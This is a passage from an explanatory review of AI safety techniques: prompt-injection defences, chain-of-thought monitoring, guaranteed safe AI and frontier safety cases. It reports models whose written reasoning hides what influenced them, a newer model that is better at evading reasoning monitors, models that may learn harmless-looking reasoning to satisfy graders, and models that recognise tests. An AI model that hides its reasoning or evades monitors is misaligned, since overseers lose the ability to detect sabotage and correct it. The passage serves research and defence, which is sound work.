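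One alternative is to assume that an attacker will fool the model and to limit the harm. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) do this in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. In their system, one model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. Another model reads untrusted documents but cannot use any tools. Conventional software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks actions that break a stated policy. If a document supplies an email address, for example, the policy can forbid sending private files to that address.

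The guarantee comes from the conventional software, so it holds even if both models misbehave in response to the documents. The system completed 77 per cent of the tasks in a standard set, compared with 84 per cent for an agent without this protection. A document can still mislead the user with false information, and someone has to write the policies.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Most leading models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers use other models to monitor this text for signs of bad intentions. It is much easier to read than a saliency map but, like a saliency map, it may not reflect what produced the answer.

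Researchers at Anthropic tested in 2025 whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer, using a method similar to the marker exchange on chest X-rays. They added a hint to a question and examined the cases in which it changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only about 25 per cent of these cases. In the rest, a monitor reading the reasoning would not have learned why the model answered as it did.

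OpenAI uses the term monitorability for how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Its latest monitorability results are worse than its earlier ones, and in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning. thezvi notes that monitors with access to both the reasoning and the actions could still catch certain attempts at sabotage or escape, but expects that monitoring the reasoning will soon lose its value where it matters most.

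If a grader rewards harmless-looking reasoning during training, a model may learn to write it without changing what it does. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI therefore wants to keep automated graders from seeing the reasoning. This removes the direct incentive, but a model can still learn in other ways to write less revealing text.

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed that the whole industry should limit how far models advance until developers have adequate safeguards. The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). To compare models, OpenAI suggested using perplexity, among other measures. For a text of n tokens, it is

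perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave it a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, and better predictions give lower values. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, not how easy it is to monitor. It could help to say when a model has reached a threshold, but developers would need another test to show that they can monitor it.

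### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers consider evidence from tests and monitors inadequate for very capable systems and want proofs instead. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a programme with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification within the world model. Its 17 authors include Seshia, Russell, Tegmark and Clark Barrett, one of the designers of Reluplex.

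The taxiing proofs have this structure on a small scale. The image generator and the equations of motion form the world model, and the specification is that the aircraft stays on the runway. For a general-purpose agent, the world model would have to include computer networks and people, and the specification would have to define harm.

Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that formal verification is not feasible for the threats that matter most. A proof is about symbols, and it applies to the world only as far as the mathematical model it uses describes the world correctly. Proving that a new molecule is harmless, for example, would require an accurate model of the human body and detailed measurements of its state. Dickson expects neither to become available soon, even with help from advanced AI.

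Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a guarantee depends on the quality of its world model. They allow models that include uncertainty and proofs that limit the probability of harm without ruling it out. They also do not require analysing a large network's weights. An untrusted AI system could propose a design or a control program together with a proof, and a small, trusted checker would reject anything it could not confirm. This is easiest to imagine for software or a power grid, where engineers already have good models.

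Proofs may become easier to find. thezvi mentions a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, that someone produced with Claude in the proof assistant Lean. But mathematicians had already stated that hypothesis precisely. Nobody has stated "the agent causes no serious harm" that precisely, so better proof-finding does not answer Dickson's main objection. His objection is much weaker for narrow systems with a clear boundary, such as the email policy above.

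### Safety cases for frontier models

Developers have turned to safety cases, which can combine proofs with other evidence. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of the most capable models should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, where "safe enough" means that it poses no unacceptable risks.

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe four kinds of argument that a developer could make:

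- **Inability:** the model cannot cause a catastrophe even if it tries.
- **Control:** safeguards would stop it.
- **Trustworthiness:** it could cause a catastrophe but would not.
- **Deference:** other AI systems that have earned trust judge it to be safe.

Arguments from inability are the simplest to test, but they fail as models improve. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest risk level, "Critical", for cybersecurity, so that model's cybersecurity safety case has to rely on control or trustworthiness. Both are hard to support with tests because the model may recognise that it is being tested.

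OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documents before any frontier training run with reinforcement learning continues. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". It does not expect them to be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

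The documents would cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes a proposed review that resembles practice in older safety-critical industries. A member of another team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

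The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning training, not the use of a finished model inside or outside OpenAI, and everyone with a veto works for the company. thezvi thinks following them would be a great improvement but would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He distrusts arguments that list known risks and address each one, since the list may be incomplete. He also wants OpenAI to count attempted misbehavior as an incident even when a safeguard stops it.

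*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), written by specialists from older industries, criticises how people have conceived safety cases for frontier AI. Its definition of a safety case refers to deployment "in a given context". A general-purpose model has no limits on its use comparable to a car's operational design domain, so its developer has to argue about contexts that nobody has listed. Habli also helped to write AMLAS, the guidance behind SMIRK's safety case.

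By mid-November 2026, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. It also signed agreements with four outside assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes this but points out that the assessors have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

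One of the assessors, Apollo Research, will place six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. It will assess four claims: that training did not reward such subversion, that demanding tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its published reports, but cannot ask it to remove findings because they are unfavourable. The claim about detectable reasoning may be the hardest to support, given GPT-6.2 Astra's results against monitors. The claim about internal use partly depends on that one, because attempts that monitors miss are not recorded.
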